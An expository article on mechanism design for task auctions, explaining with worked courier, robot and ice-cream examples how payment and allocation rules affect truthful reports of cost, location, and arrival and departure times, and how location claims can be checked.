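# Truthful situation reports in task auctions: verification, penalties and their limits

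## Task auctions and the reports they depend on

A task auction assigns a task to one of several agents based on their bids and reports, usually with a payment to the winner. The agents may be building firms, couriers, robots or computer programs. Each normally names a price. Often it also makes a situation report, a statement about its own circumstances, such as where it is, when it arrived or how it has recently moved. A courier near a parcel is worth more to the sender than one across town, so the auction has to take position into account. This gives a courier that wants the work a reason to claim to be closer than it is.

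Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to the outcome the designer wants. This is difficult because the participants know things the designer does not. Since the 1960s the field has had a good method for getting participants to report prices truthfully. That method does not carry over to situation reports, and in its usual form it makes some false reports profitable.

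### How a task auction runs

Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, describe an auction that they built to share out work among mobile robots. It has five steps:

1. The auctioneer announces a task, the equipment it needs and a formula for scoring fitness.
2. Every robot with the right equipment computes its own score.
3. Each robot sends its score as a bid.
4. After 1.5 seconds the auctioneer closes the bidding and gives the best-scoring robot a contract of limited length.
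5. The auctioneer monitors progress and renews the contract while the work advances.

One possible formula is the straight-line distance from the robot to the job, with shorter distances scoring better. Under that formula, the whole bid is a situation report. Gerkey and Matarić could trust the reports because they had programmed the robots themselves, and they list "honest and cooperative" robots among their assumptions.

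The robots' reports could still be false. In one set of trials, the experimenters cut the motor power of a robot that was pushing a box. It stayed in radio contact and kept presenting itself as fit to push, so another robot had to detect the lack of progress and exclude it from later offers. This false report was an error, whereas a misreport, in the sense that matters for incentives, differs from the truth as the agent knows it. *Agora* (2026) also deals mainly with error. Language-model agents bid for steps of a reasoning problem, some of them overconfidently, and the system calibrates their stated confidence before it awards each step. Such a correction works only if past claims are a fair guide to present ones, which is doubtful once agents choose their claims with the correction in mind.

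Deliberate misreports are a concern when bidders have independent owners. In their robotics survey *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005) describe the usual arrangement, in which each robot plans how it would do the task, works out its costs and includes them in its bid. They list penalties for breach of contract among the problems still to be solved.

### Why second-price payment makes costs honest

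Suppose a delivery platform needs someone to collect a parcel, and three couriers are free. The job would cost 6 for courier A, 8 for courier B and 5 for courier C, counting fuel, time and the other work they would give up. Each courier knows its own cost, but the platform knows none of them. Assume for now that the platform does not mind how long the pickup takes.

The auctioneer could choose the lowest ask and pay that amount. But a courier that asks exactly its cost then earns nothing by winning, so each will ask for more, and how much more it should ask depends on what the others are likely to do. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, analyzes the equivalent sale, in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays its bid. Their values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If each bids half its value, neither can do better by changing its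 bid, but to work this out each has to know the distribution of the other's value.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described an auction that avoids the guesswork. In its procurement form, the lowest ask wins and the buyer pays the second-lowest ask. Here C wins with an ask of 5 and receives 6. C's ask determines whether it wins, but A's ask determines how much it receives. If C had asked 5.5, it would still have received 6. If it had asked 7, it would have lost to A and missed a gain of 1. A could win by asking 4, but it would receive C's 5 for a job that costs it 6. So no courier can do better than by asking its true cost, whatever the other two ask.

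### Adding speed to the auction

Now suppose a pickup is worth 20 to the platform, minus 1 for every minute the parcel waits. A is 8 minutes away, B is 4 and C is 12.

Buyers who care about more than price often use a scoring auction, in which they publish a formula for scoring offers and the highest score wins. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) gives the example of "A+B" bidding for American highway work, in which the authority considers both each firm's price and its completion time, counting each day at its estimated cost to road users. By 2003, 38 states used A+B bidding for large projects where time was critical. The platform uses a simpler formula, the value of the pickup minus the price the courier asks. If all three report honestly, the scores are as follows.

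| Courier | Cost | Minutes away | Value to platform | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

B wins. The platform sets the payment by the second-score rule. Asker and Cantillon define this rule as requiring the winner to deliver a contract worth the second-best score. The best losing score is A's 6 and B's pickup is worth 16, so the platform pays B 10. B gains 2 and the platform keeps 6.

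Costs still come out honestly. B receives 10 for any ask below 10 and loses the job if it asks more. A could beat B only by asking less than 4, and it would then receive 12 − 8 = 4, which is 2 short of its cost. In general, write *c* for the winner's cost, *d* for its distance in minutes and *s* for the best losing score. The winner receives 20 − *d* − *s*, and its gain is

20 − *d* − *c* − *s*.

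This expression is the score the winner would have had with an honest ask (20 − *d* − *c*), minus the score it had to beat, so winning is worthwhile exactly when an honest ask would have won. The winner's actual ask does not appear in the expression.

### Types, truthfulness and the participation constraint

An agent's type is everything relevant that it knows and the designer does not. In the price-only auction, a courier's type was its cost. Once speed matters, its type is its cost and position. When agents come and go, the type can include their arrival and departure times, as in *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007).

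A mechanism consists of a rule for choosing the outcome and a rule for payments. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no agent gains by misreporting its type. The strictest version requires honesty to be a dominant strategy, one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Economists also use a weaker version, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, in which honesty has to be best only on average, when everyone else is honest and all agents hold correct beliefs about how likely each type is. Second-price payment meets the stricter standard for costs, so B can bid well without knowing anything about A and C. Where some lies are impossible, Parkes requires only that the truth do at least as well as any other report an agent of that type can make.

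The participation constraint requires that an honest agent not lose by taking part. Nisan and many others call it individual rationality. The second-score auction satisfies it because losers neither pay nor receive anything and an honest winner receives at least its cost. Without this constraint, a designer could eliminate lying with rules so harsh that no sensible courier would bid.

The revelation principle, which Nisan proves, is the standard justification for asking agents for their types directly instead of using a more elaborate procedure to draw the information out. If agents have dominant strategies in a procedure, however many rounds it has and whatever messages it permits, the designer can replace it with a mechanism that asks for types and plays those strategies on the agents' behalf. The outcome and payments stay the same, and no agent has a reason to lie, because lying would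 amount to playing a worse strategy in the original procedure. The principle has limits that matter for situation reports. Parkes gives an example in which it fails because agents can send messages only while they are present.

### What a false position earns

Suppose A claims to be at the pickup already, while still asking 6. Its score rises from 6 to 14 and it wins. The best losing score is now B's 8, so the platform pays A 20 − 8 = 12, and A gains 6. The parcel still waits 8 minutes, so the platform has paid 12 for a pickup worth 12, and its net benefit falls from 6 to 0. B loses the 2 it would have earned. A's gain of 6 is less than the 8 that the platform and B lose together, because the job went to a worse-placed courier.

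The platform cannot see the actual delay, *d*, so it pays according to the reported delay, *r*, and the winner's gain becomes 20 − *r* − *c* − *s*. This gain still does not depend on the winner's ask, but it does depend on the winner's report about its position, and every minute taken off the reported delay adds 1 to the payment. A small lie does nothing for A, which needs to claim less than 6 minutes to overtake B. Once A claims less than that, a bigger lie always increases its gain. If nobody checks the reports, claiming zero delay is a dominant strategy for all three couriers.

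That includes B, the courier who should win. If only B claims to be on the spot, B still gets the job, but the platform pays 14 instead of 10. If all three claim it, position no longer affects the ranking, and the job goes to the cheapest courier, who is also the farthest away.

| Who claims zero minutes | Winner | Payment | Winner's gain | Platform's net benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
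| Nobody | B | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A only | A | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B only | B | 14 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| All three | C | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The platform does slightly better when everyone lies than when A lies alone, because competing exaggerations push the payment down. But the total is only 3, compared with 8 if everyone had reported honestly.

Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give an example with the same structure, in which the doubtful report is about reliability. A film company values a finished rendering job at 300. Three contractors have costs of 100, 150 and 200, and their chances of finishing are 50%, 90% and 100%. If they report honestly, their scores, measured as expected value minus cost, are 50, 120 and 100, so the second contractor wins and receives 170. But if the first contractor claims to be certain of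 finishing, it wins and receives 180 for work that costs it 100. The company then pays 180 for a 50% chance of getting a job worth 300. Ramchurn and colleagues attribute the problem to the reported probability, which raises the value the buyer expects without changing the agent's cost, so a higher claim can only help the agent.

### Price bids and situation reports

A price bid states a preference, the least that an agent would accept for the job, and it is hard to say what evidence could refute it. A courier's fuel receipts are a start, but its cost also includes the work it turns down and the bother of the trip. A situation report states a fact, such as whether courier A was at the pickup when it said so, and a phone's location record, a camera or the courier's actual arrival time could help to check it. Yet the auction handles price bids quite well and goes wrong on situation reports.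 This is because a courier that understates its cost bears the consequence itself, by winning a job that pays too little, while the platform bears the delay when a courier understates its distance. How easy either statement is to verify has little to do with it.

The usual theory assumes that each participant's value depends only on their own private information. However, the platform's value for a pickup by A depends on something only A knows. Nisan warns that most of the standard results no longer hold when values are interdependent in this way.

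Taking the reported position out of the payment would not remove the incentive to lie. If the platform paid every winner a flat 10, A would still gain 4 by claiming to be near enough to win. As long as nearer couriers are more likely to get the job, and the job is worth having, a courier can profit by falsely claiming to be near.

The same fact can give bidders a reason to lie in one auction but not in another. Driving to the pickup uses fuel, so A's distance is already part of its cost of 6, which second-price payment gives it no reason to misstate. Distance becomes a problem when it also affects what the buyer gets. If the platform did not care about delay, it would not need to ask where A was. In a robot auction where driving was the only cost and the auctioneer paid the winner the second-shortest distance bid, even selfish robots would do best to report their distances correctly.

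The completion time in a highway bid is a promise. The firm chooses it, by hiring more crews or working nights, and the second-score rule assumes that the winner delivers what it contracted for. Courier A cannot choose to be zero minutes away, because its report describes a position it already has. However, if the platform observes the pickup and pays according to the actual delay, the report works much like a promise.

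Because most of the theory was developed for prices, a proof that a task auction is truthful may not cover situation reports. *TRUST-SC* (2026) presents an auction for spatial crowdsourcing (jobs that people carry out at particular places) that clusters workers and filters them by quality before bidding starts. The paper excludes these two stages from its proof on the grounds that they do not depend on bids or asks, then argues that nobody gains by misstating a price. That may well be right about prices, but the proof does not establish whether a worker could gain by falsifying the information used for clustering and filtering.

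A designer who has to rely on situation reports has four tools: allocation rules that make a lie useless, checks, payment based on observed results, and penalties. Many practical schemes combine several of them.

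## False arrival and departure times

Payment rules handle reports about time better than most other situation reports. An agent in a task auction may report when it became available and how long it can stay, and it may gain by lying about either. The right prices can remove every gain from turning up late or leaving early. The designer does not need fines, but must be able to stop agents from claiming to be present when they are not.

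### Agents that come and go

In the standard model, the auctioneer has one item to allocate in each period, such as an hour on a shared computer. An item that nobody uses in its period is lost. Each agent wants one item, and its type is (*a*, *d*, *w*). The arrival time *a* is the first period in which the agent can take part, the departure time *d* is the last period in which an item is useful to it, and *w* is what an item is worth to it. Only the agent knows its type. The auctioneer must decide who gets each item without knowing who will arrive later.

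Most of this literature is about agents that buy. In a task auction, agents sell their work, so each has a cost instead of a value, and the lowest ask wins instead of the highest bid. The same conditions for truthfulness apply, but the guarantees about total value below are for buyers.

### How waiting pays

Parkes gives the example of Jane, who can make one ice cream an hour and has three possible customers.

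| Buyer | Present in | Value of an ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1 and 2 | 100 |
| 2 | Hours 1 and 2 | 80 |
| 3 | Hour 2 | 60 |

Suppose Jane runs a separate second-price auction each hour. If everyone is honest, buyer 1 wins the first auction and pays 80, then buyer 2 wins the second and pays 60. But buyer 1 can do better by staying away until the second auction. Buyer 2 then wins the first without competition and pays nothing, and buyer 1 beats buyer 3 in the second and pays 60. Buyer 1's gain rises from 20 to 40, while Jane's revenue falls from 140 to 60.

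Buyer 1 could get the same price by arriving on time and bidding 61, deliberately losing the first auction to buyer 2. So once timing matters, agents may also have a reason to lie about their values.

Each auction would be truthful on its own, but in a series of auctions a bidder can choose which one to win, and so which rivals set its price. Waiting is risky, because if buyer 3 had valued the ice cream at 90, buyer 1 would have lost 10 by waiting. The problem disappears if every agent can use only a single period.

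Couriers have the same incentive. Suppose a platform has one delivery in each of two hours and three couriers with costs of 10, 14 and 20. The first two couriers are on shift for both hours, and the third only for the second. If the first courier reports their arrival honestly, they win the first delivery and receive 14. If they log on an hour late, they win the second delivery and receive 20.

Parkes's remedy changes only the payment. Jane still serves the highest unserved bidder each hour, but each winner pays its critical price, the lowest bid that would have won in some hour of its reported window. Buyer 1 gets its ice cream in hour 1. It could have bid anything above 60 and still been served in hour 2, so it pays 60. Buyer 2 also pays 60. Jane collects the money when a buyer leaves, because she may not know the price until then.

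If the other buyers are honest, the critical prices for buyers 1 and 2 are as follows.

| Reported window | Price for buyer 1 | Price for buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hours | 60 | 60 |
| Hour 1 only | 80 | 100 |
| Hour 2 only | 60 | 60 |

Neither buyer can lower its price by reporting a shorter window than it has.

### Hiding presence and inventing it

The table also shows a profitable lie. If buyer 1 had to leave after hour 1 and said so, it would pay 80. By claiming that it could stay for both hours, it would get the same ice cream in hour 1 for 60.

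Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005), in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, exclude such lies with two assumptions:

- **No early arrival:** an agent cannot report an arrival time before its true one.
- **No late departure:** an agent cannot report a departure time after its true one.

An agent's misreport set, meaning the false reports it can make without certain detection, then contains only windows that lie inside the true one, combined with any value. This is because agents can hide their presence but cannot "create a phantom presence" if the auctioneer can verify that they are present throughout the interval they report. For arrivals, a second reason is that an agent cannot report anything before it has heard of the auction.

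The auctioneer may not need to monitor anyone to discourage false departure times. The operator of a shared computer can run a job early and hold the result until the departure time the user reported. A user who overstated how long it could wait would then get its result too late. Jane cannot do this with ice cream, which melts, but Parkes points out that she may know when a tour group has to leave.

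The assumption about departures is much harder to drop than the one about arrivals. Hajiaghayi and colleagues note that almost all of their auctions stay truthful even if agents can claim to arrive early. An agent that does so may win an item before it is there to use it.

### The monotonicity theorem

One type dominates another if its arrival is no later, its departure is no earlier and its value is strictly higher. An allocation rule is monotone if an agent that wins with one report would also win with any report that dominates it, with the other agents' reports held fixed.

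Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that, under the two assumptions, a designer can find payments that make an allocation rule truthful if and only if the rule is monotone. These payments are the critical prices. The critical price *p*(*a*, *d*) is the lowest value at which an agent reporting the window from *a* to *d* would win, with the other reports fixed.

The argument that monotone rules are truthful starts from two properties of the price *p*(*a*, *d*): it does not depend on the value the agent reports, and it cannot fall as the window narrows. If a narrow window had a price of 50 and a wider window containing it had a price of 70, an agent reporting the narrow window and a value of 55 would win, while an agent reporting the wide window and a value of 65 would lose. But the second report dominates the first, so the rule would not be monotone.

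An agent whose true type is (*a*, *d*, *w*) can report only its true window or a narrower one, and every narrower window costs at least as much. If *w* is above *p*(*a*, *d*), the agent wins the item at the lowest price available to it by reporting truthfully. If *w* is below *p*(*a*, *d*), every winning report costs the agent more than the item is worth to it.

Conversely, suppose a rule is not monotone, so that a patient agent with a value of 65 loses but would have won by reporting a shorter stay and a value of 55. By the participation constraint, an agent for whom that report is honest pays at most 55. The report is in the patient agent's misreport set, so the patient agent can make it and gain at least 10. No payments can prevent this as long as losers receive nothing.

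That last condition is essential, because Parkes shows that a designer willing to pay losers can make a non-monotone rule truthful. In his example, an agent with a value of 10 wins if it reports one period and loses if it reports two. The auctioneer keeps the patient agent honest by paying it 100 for losing, which few buyers of services would want to do.

Randomized rules also need a different condition. Hajiaghayi and colleagues state their theorem for these rules as well, applying monotonicity to the chance of winning. But their proof of the converse has an agent of the dominated type report the dominating one, which the two assumptions forbid if the windows differ. Parkes later gave a truthful randomized rule that violates the stated condition. In his example, a patient agent who values winning at 10 has an even chance of winning, and could win for certain by claiming to leave earlier.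 But it would then pay 9 and gain only 1, less than it expects to gain from an even chance at a much lower price.

Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the auctioneer also keeps bids secret. Parkes imagines that buyer 3 can see the earlier bids and decides to bid 1,000 if someone has bid 100, and 60 otherwise. Buyer 1 then pays 80 if it is honest and 60 if it bids 90. Honesty is still buyer 1's best choice when the other buyers are honest, but it may not be when they aren't.

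### How much value truthfulness costs

Jane's rule of serving the highest unserved bidder is monotone. A losing agent does not affect who else wins, so if it loses with one report, it also loses with a lower value or a shorter stay.

The rule can waste items because it ignores how long buyers can wait. Suppose one buyer can use only hour 1 and values it at 10, while another can use either hour and values one hour at 11. The rule gives hour 1 to the second buyer. The first buyer leaves, hour 2 goes unused, and the total value is 11 instead of 21.

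Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that the auction always achieves at least half the total value of an ideal plan made with advance knowledge of all arrivals. If the plan serves an agent that the auction does not, that agent was present and unserved in the period when the plan serves it, so the auction must have given that period to someone with at least as high a value. Each winner's value therefore offsets at most one such loss, in addition to the winner's own place in the plan, so the plan's total is at most twice the auction's.

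They also proved that no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than half. The proof uses three situations with two hours and two main agents, X and Y. X is worth slightly more than 1 and Y exactly 1.

1. X can use only hour 1, and Y can use either hour. An auction that guarantees more than half must serve both, X first. It would also have to serve X if X were worth slightly less, so X pays less than its value and makes a profit.
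2. X and Y can both use either hour, and an agent of enormous value arrives for hour 2. X could pretend that it had to leave after hour 1, which would put the auctioneer back in the first situation as far as anyone could tell at the time. To keep X honest, the auction has to serve it. Hour 2 must go to the newcomer, so X gets hour 1 and Y gets nothing.
3. X can use either hour, Y can use only hour 1, and nobody else comes. To guarantee more than half, the auction must serve Y first and X second, and Y makes a profit.

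But Y in the second situation can pretend to be Y in the third. The two situations look the same when the auctioneer allocates hour 1, so the lie turns Y's loss into a profit. No truthful auction can therefore handle all three situations. Both lies in the proof are reports of early departures, which no check on presence would catch.

Without the need for truthfulness, the best deterministic method known to Parkes guarantees about 62% of the ideal value (a ratio of 1.618), but that method is not monotone. The difference between 62% and 50% is therefore a loss caused by private information about timing. Both figures are for the worst case and don't measure how the auctions usually perform.

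The half guarantee also holds with several identical items per period. If agents can arrive at any moment and the auctioneer can interrupt a job, Hajiaghayi and colleagues guarantee one fifth. The auctioneer then multiplies a running job's bid by 2 to the power of the fraction completed, so the job's advantage over newcomers grows as it progresses.

The seller may do much worse than the agents. Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe a line of *n* buyers with overlapping stays, each with a value of 2, and one buyer with a value of 1 at each end. A Vickrey-style auction run with full knowledge of the arrivals would collect *n*. The truthful auction collects 1 from the first of the *n* buyers and nothing from the others.

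### When agents can overstate their stay

If agents can report any arrival and departure times, the guarantee no longer holds. Hajiaghayi and colleagues report a theorem by Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan about a closely related auction of items that expire. With unrestricted misreports, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/*M* of the ideal value, where *M* is the number of items, so the most it can guarantee with 100 items is 1%.

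Parkes shows that false departures alone are enough to rule out any constant guarantee, even if nobody can claim to arrive early. Suppose an auction over *M* periods did guarantee some fixed share of the ideal value. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that can use only period 1 must be able to win at some finite price. Otherwise the auction could turn away an agent of enormous value.
2. A patient agent that would pay more than this price must also win, since it could claim to be leaving after period 1.
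3. It must win in period 1. If the auctioneer made it wait, a more valuable agent could turn up in each later period, able to use only that period. The auction would have to serve all of these, and the patient agent would wish it had lied.
4. The patient agent must therefore pay the same as an impatient one. If patience earned a discount, an impatient agent would claim to be patient, get its item in period 1 at the lower price, and leave.

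Now let *M* patient agents arrive in period 1 with nearly equal values. The ideal plan serves one in each period. The auction can serve only one of them, because any that wins must win in period 1. Patient agents are valuable to the auctioneer because they can be served later, but the auctioneer cannot use this flexibility if anyone can claim to be patient.

Holding back the benefit solves the problem where the benefit can be delayed. Hajiaghayi and colleagues and Parkes both give the exact condition for truthfulness when agents cannot report an early arrival but can report any departure. The rule must be monotone, and no agent may receive its item before the period in which its critical price first reaches its lowest level. In the ice-cream example, buyer 1's price is 80 if it leaves after hour 1 and 60 if it stays for hour 2, so it should not get the ice cream before hour 2. A computer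 operator can meet this condition without wasting capacity by running the job in hour 1 and releasing the result in hour 2. Jane would have to leave hour 1 free for someone else, and if there was nobody else, she would lose a sale.

Another option is to accept the weaker Bayes-Nash standard. Parkes describes an auction for settings where the designer and all the agents share a correct statistical model of who is likely to arrive. The auctioneer makes the decisions with the highest expected total value and sets payments so that each agent can expect to gain exactly what its presence adds to that total. An agent that lies about its departure leads the auctioneer to worse decisions and bears the loss itself. Nor can an agent expect to gain by reporting its arrival late, provided that delaying a report can never raise the expected total. But an agent that thinks the auctioneer has misjudged future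 demand may still have a reason to lie.

### Designs that reward a late arrival

Monotonicity is easy to break by accident, for example in auctions that learn a price from early bids. In one such auction, the auctioneer has a single item that does not expire, and bidders arrive in random order. The auctioneer watches roughly the first 37% of them without selling, then sells to the next bidder who beats the best bid so far, at the price of that earlier bid. This is a standard solution to the problem of hiring the best of a series of applicants who appear one at a time.

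Parkes gives an example with six bidders, in which the auctioneer uses the first two bids only to set a price for later bidders. The first bidder values the item at 6 and can stay until period 7. The next two value it at 2 and 4, and a fourth, who values it at 8, arrives in period 6. If all are honest, the auctioneer sets a price of 6 and sells to the fourth bidder. But if the first bidder delays its report until period 5, the bids of 2 and 4 set the price, and the first bidder wins and pays 4.

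Letting early bidders win fixes this. When the learning phase ends, if the highest bidder so far is still there, the auctioneer offers it the item at the second-highest bid. In the example, the first bidder arrives on time and wins for 2. If the highest bidder has left, the auctioneer waits for someone to beat its bid. This auction is truthful even when agents can report any departure time. With many bidders in random order, it achieves on average at least about 37% of the highest value, and revenue of at least about 14% of the second-highest.

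Promises to customers can cause the same trouble. *Truthful Online Scheduling with Commitments* (Azar, Kalp-Shaltiel and colleagues, 2015) studies cloud computing, where a user needs to know well before the deadline whether a job will finish. In the paper's basic method, the scheduler doubles the length of each job and tries to fit it into the first half of its time window on a simulated server. If the simulated job finishes, the scheduler promises to complete the real one and runs it in the second half of the window.

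They give an example with two jobs that both arrive at time 0:

- Job 1 is worth 1, takes 1 unit of time and has a deadline of 8.
- Job 2 is worth 10, takes 2 units of time and has a deadline of 100.

Job 2 has the higher value per unit of time, so it occupies the imaginary server from 0 to 4. Job 1 has to finish its simulation by time 4, half-way through its window, so the scheduler rejects it. If its owner instead claims that it arrived at time 4, the window runs from 4 to 8 and the half-way point is 6. The imaginary server is now free, so the doubled job runs from 4 to 6 and the scheduler accepts it. Job 1 wins by reporting a shorter window because the cut-off depends on the reported arrival, and a later arrival moves the cut-off later.

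Azar and colleagues repair this by running the simulation in several intervals within the reported window and accepting the job if it succeeds in any of them. They choose the intervals so that reporting a shorter window can only remove chances of acceptance or make them worse. The repair weakens the guarantee. With very generous deadlines, the basic method guarantees about one fifth of the ideal value on one server if arrival times are public. The repaired method guarantees about one ninth on one server and about 1/94 on several. It also requires the time window to be more than 12 times the length of the job on one server, up from 4, and more than 140 times on several. These figures are what the proofs establish, and the paper suggests that better constants may be possible.

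### Task markets with two sides

In many task markets the people with jobs also come and go. In *Models for Truthful Online Double Auctions*, Bredin and Parkes (2005) study a market where each seller can do one job while present and each buyer has one job to give out. The jobs are identical, and each takes one period. The market operator pairs buyers with sellers and must never have paid out more than it has taken in.

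Each agent faces a price in every period. The price cannot depend on the agent's own value or its arrival and departure times. It also cannot depend on the values of others who might still trade, since a buyer could otherwise change its bid to lower a seller's price and make a deal possible. Once a buyer's price rises above its value, that buyer can no longer trade, even if the price later falls.

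The final price is the highest that the agent has faced in a stretch of periods, and the way this stretch is chosen gives agents a reason to report their times honestly. No agent can wait longer than some known limit *K*, so the operator starts counting *K* periods before the reported departure, even if the agent had not arrived by then. Bredin and Parkes give an example with *K* = 5 and a buyer who arrives in period 10 and values the item at 6. The prices in periods 8, 9 and 10 are 7, 5 and 4. If the buyer reports that it will leave in period 13, the count begins in period 8, and the buyer cannot trade because the price of 7 is above its value. If it can stay until period 14 and reports this, the count begins in period 9, and it can trade in period 10 at a price of 5.

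A later departure therefore never raises the price, and the reported arrival does not affect it. Delay can only make an agent miss a chance to trade. Agents could still gain by reporting a later departure than their true one, so the operator holds back the completed work until the buyer's reported departure and the money until the seller's. This should deter a buyer with a real deadline. It is less likely to deter a courier, who may not care whether the money arrives at five o'clock or at nine. The model assumes that a seller will not accept payment after its true departure.

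Bredin and Parkes also simulated markets with 2,000 buyers and 2,000 sellers to compare ways of setting prices. A fixed price did reasonably well when values were stable. When values moved a lot or trade was thin, the best method computed prices from current bids and sometimes gave up a trade to keep bids truthful. With this method, the operator kept money worth 11.8% of the ideal gains from trade when values were fairly stable, and 5.1% when they were volatile. The simulation tested how the designs perform when agents report honestly, not whether people would do so.

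### Swaps without payments

All the remedies so far rely on never charging less for a narrower window, but some markets don't use money. Lesca (2025), in *Online Housing Market*, studies people who each own one item, such as a dormitory room, and want to exchange it for another. They arrive and leave at different times, and each must have a final item on leaving. As before, agents can claim a later arrival or an earlier departure than the true one, but they cannot claim to be present when they are not. The organizer can enforce this by taking each item on arrival and handing over the new one only at departure.

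In one simple procedure, each person takes the best remaining item when they leave. Lesca proved that this is the only procedure that works without knowledge of the future and always gives a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that no other feasible allocation would help someone without hurting anyone else. But people can gain by arriving late or leaving early, and some leave with an item they like less than their own. A designer who requires Pareto efficiency therefore cannot prevent any of these three problems.

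If people choose in order of arrival instead, nobody gains by leaving early. Some people can still gain by arriving late, and Lesca shows that no fixed way of ordering the choices by arrival and departure times can prevent this. Someone who likes their own room best may gain by staying away until a person with an earlier choice has left.

The other procedures use trading cycles. Each person in a group points to the owner of the item they like best. Wherever the pointing forms a loop, each person in it gets the item they chose, and the rest repeat the process. Nobody ends up with an item they like less than their own. If everyone were present at once, nobody could gain by lying about their preferences. When people arrive and leave at different times, the difficulty is deciding how to group them.

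| How the procedure forms groups | Can late arrival pay? | Can early departure pay? |
|---|---|---|
| When someone not yet in a group leaves, the others present who are not in a group trade, and the leaver keeps their own item | Yes | No |
| People who are due to leave in the same scheduled interval trade, if they are present when the first of them leaves | No | Yes |
| One group trades, at the first departure after a set time, and the leaver keeps their own item | No | No |

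The first procedure gets people to report their departure times honestly without any payment. A departure triggers the trade, and the person who triggers it gets nothing from it, so no one gains by claiming to leave sooner than they will. But each person trades in only one group, so an owner who expects a better item to arrive later can profit by staying away until the first group has traded.

The third procedure removes both kinds of gain because it has a single trading time that reports cannot move to anyone's advantage. Lesca acknowledges that the procedure may produce very few exchanges. Anyone who leaves before the trading time or arrives after it keeps the item they brought.

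## False claims about location and recent movement

In the timing models, an agent could hide its presence but could not claim to be present when it was absent. That restriction does not stop a courier already on shift from lying about where it is. The platform may also want a movement report, which is a claim about where the courier was, at what times, and how long it has been idle. For example, a courier may report that it was at the depot at 2:00, reached the station at 2:10 and has been parked there since. At 2:30, the platform can use the courier's reported position, its 20 minutes of idle time, or both to decide who gets the next job.

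### Which lies each rule rewards

If the platform gives each job to the nearest courier, a courier can get more jobs by claiming to be nearer than it is. A platform that wants to share work fairly may instead choose the courier that has been idle longest. Suppose three couriers have been idle for 25, 15 and 5 minutes. The third can get the next job by leaving out its last delivery and claiming 40 minutes. The parcel may arrive just as soon, but the first courier loses its turn. The platform can work out idle time from its own records, except when a courier has been doing jobs for a competitor.

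Large platforms may also divide a city into districts and run a separate auction in each. Suppose each district has one job and uses second-price payment. The couriers in the north have costs of 5, 6 and 7, and those in the south have costs of 9 and 12. The courier with a cost of 6 loses in the north. If it claims to be in the south, it wins there and receives 9, so it gains if the longer drive adds less than 3 to its cost.

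| Rule | Lie that pays | Real behavior that also pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | Claiming to be closer | Driving closer before the job appears |
| Longest idle first | Claiming to have stopped earlier, or hiding a recent job | Turning down small jobs to keep a place in the queue |
| Separate auction in each district | Claiming to be where there are few rivals | Moving to that district |

### Moving in order to win

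A courier that parks outside a busy restaurant and reports its position is telling the truth, so checking the report cannot prevent this behavior. The platform may not want to prevent it, since the food gets picked up sooner. Whether couriers move too much depends on how the platform pays them.

In the earlier pickup example, courier A was 8 minutes away with a cost of 6, and B won with a score of 8. Suppose A expects the job and drives to within 3 minutes of the pickup beforehand. The other couriers stay where they are, and A's cost of doing the job remains 6. A's score rises to 11, so under the second-score rule A wins, receives 9 and gains 3. The total benefit also rises by 3, from 8 to 11, so A will move early only if doing so costs less than this increase.

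If the platform gives the job to the nearest courier for a flat 15, A gains 9 by winning and would spend up to 9 to get closer, for the same improvement of 3. Idle time can cause similar waste, because a courier may refuse useful work to stay at the front of the queue. To prevent this, the designer has to change the allocation or payment rule.

### The reachability check

A courier that keeps to a speed limit of 50 km/h can cover at most about 4.2 km in five minutes. If it claims to have been at two places 6 km apart within five minutes, at least one claim is false, but the check does not show which.

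Samaddar and Easwaran (2024), in *A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks*, apply this idea to a fleet of rental electric cars. The operator uses the cars' reported positions to predict how many will be available at each charging station. A false position can make a car seem closer or farther away than it is, and either error can leave customers waiting. The operator's server uses a map of roads and speed limits to calculate the farthest a car could have driven between two successive reports. It divides the distance between the two reported positions by this maximum and treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of tampering. In simulations on Singapore's road map, the ratio always stayed below 1 without tampering and exceeded 1 as soon as tampering began.

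We can learn little about dishonest couriers from these results. Samaddar and Easwaran's attacker is an outsider who alters messages on their way to the server. When the ratio exceeds 1, the server requests authentication for the car's next few messages, but a false position sent by the driver would pass. Their example of an altered message also shifts the car's reported position by 4 degrees of longitude, or about 445 km so close to the equator, while a courier may need to lie by only a kilometer or two to win a job.

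The lies this check can catch depend on what the platform already knows. Suppose a customer signs for a parcel at 2:00, which confirms where the courier was. At 2:05, the courier can claim to be anywhere within about 4.2 km of that place. If it has really driven 4 km west, it can claim to be 4 km east. If the next pickup is 6 km from where the customer signed, the courier cannot claim to be less than about 1.8 km from the pickup.

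The courier's arrival time at the pickup is less useful for catching this lie, because the check sets a maximum speed but no minimum. An early arrival can expose a courier that claimed to be farther away than it was. But "nearest first" rewards couriers for claiming to be closer than they are, and a late arrival cannot prove that they did. A courier that claims to be 1 km away and takes ten minutes to arrive may have met heavy traffic.

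Small lies can also add up if the platform compares each report only with the previous one. A parked courier could report an imaginary drive at 50 km/h and, after half an hour, seem to be 25 km from its real position. More frequent reports do not prevent this, but they make it harder to lie in response to a particular job. If couriers report every minute, a courier that hears of a job can shift its claimed position by only about 0.8 km in its next report. To shift it further, the courier has to start lying before it knows where the job will be, perhaps by always claiming to be in the busiest part of town.

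Idle time is even harder to check this way. A courier that reports the same position twice, half an hour apart, could have driven 12.5 km away and back in between. It could have made a delivery for someone else and then claimed to have been parked the whole time.

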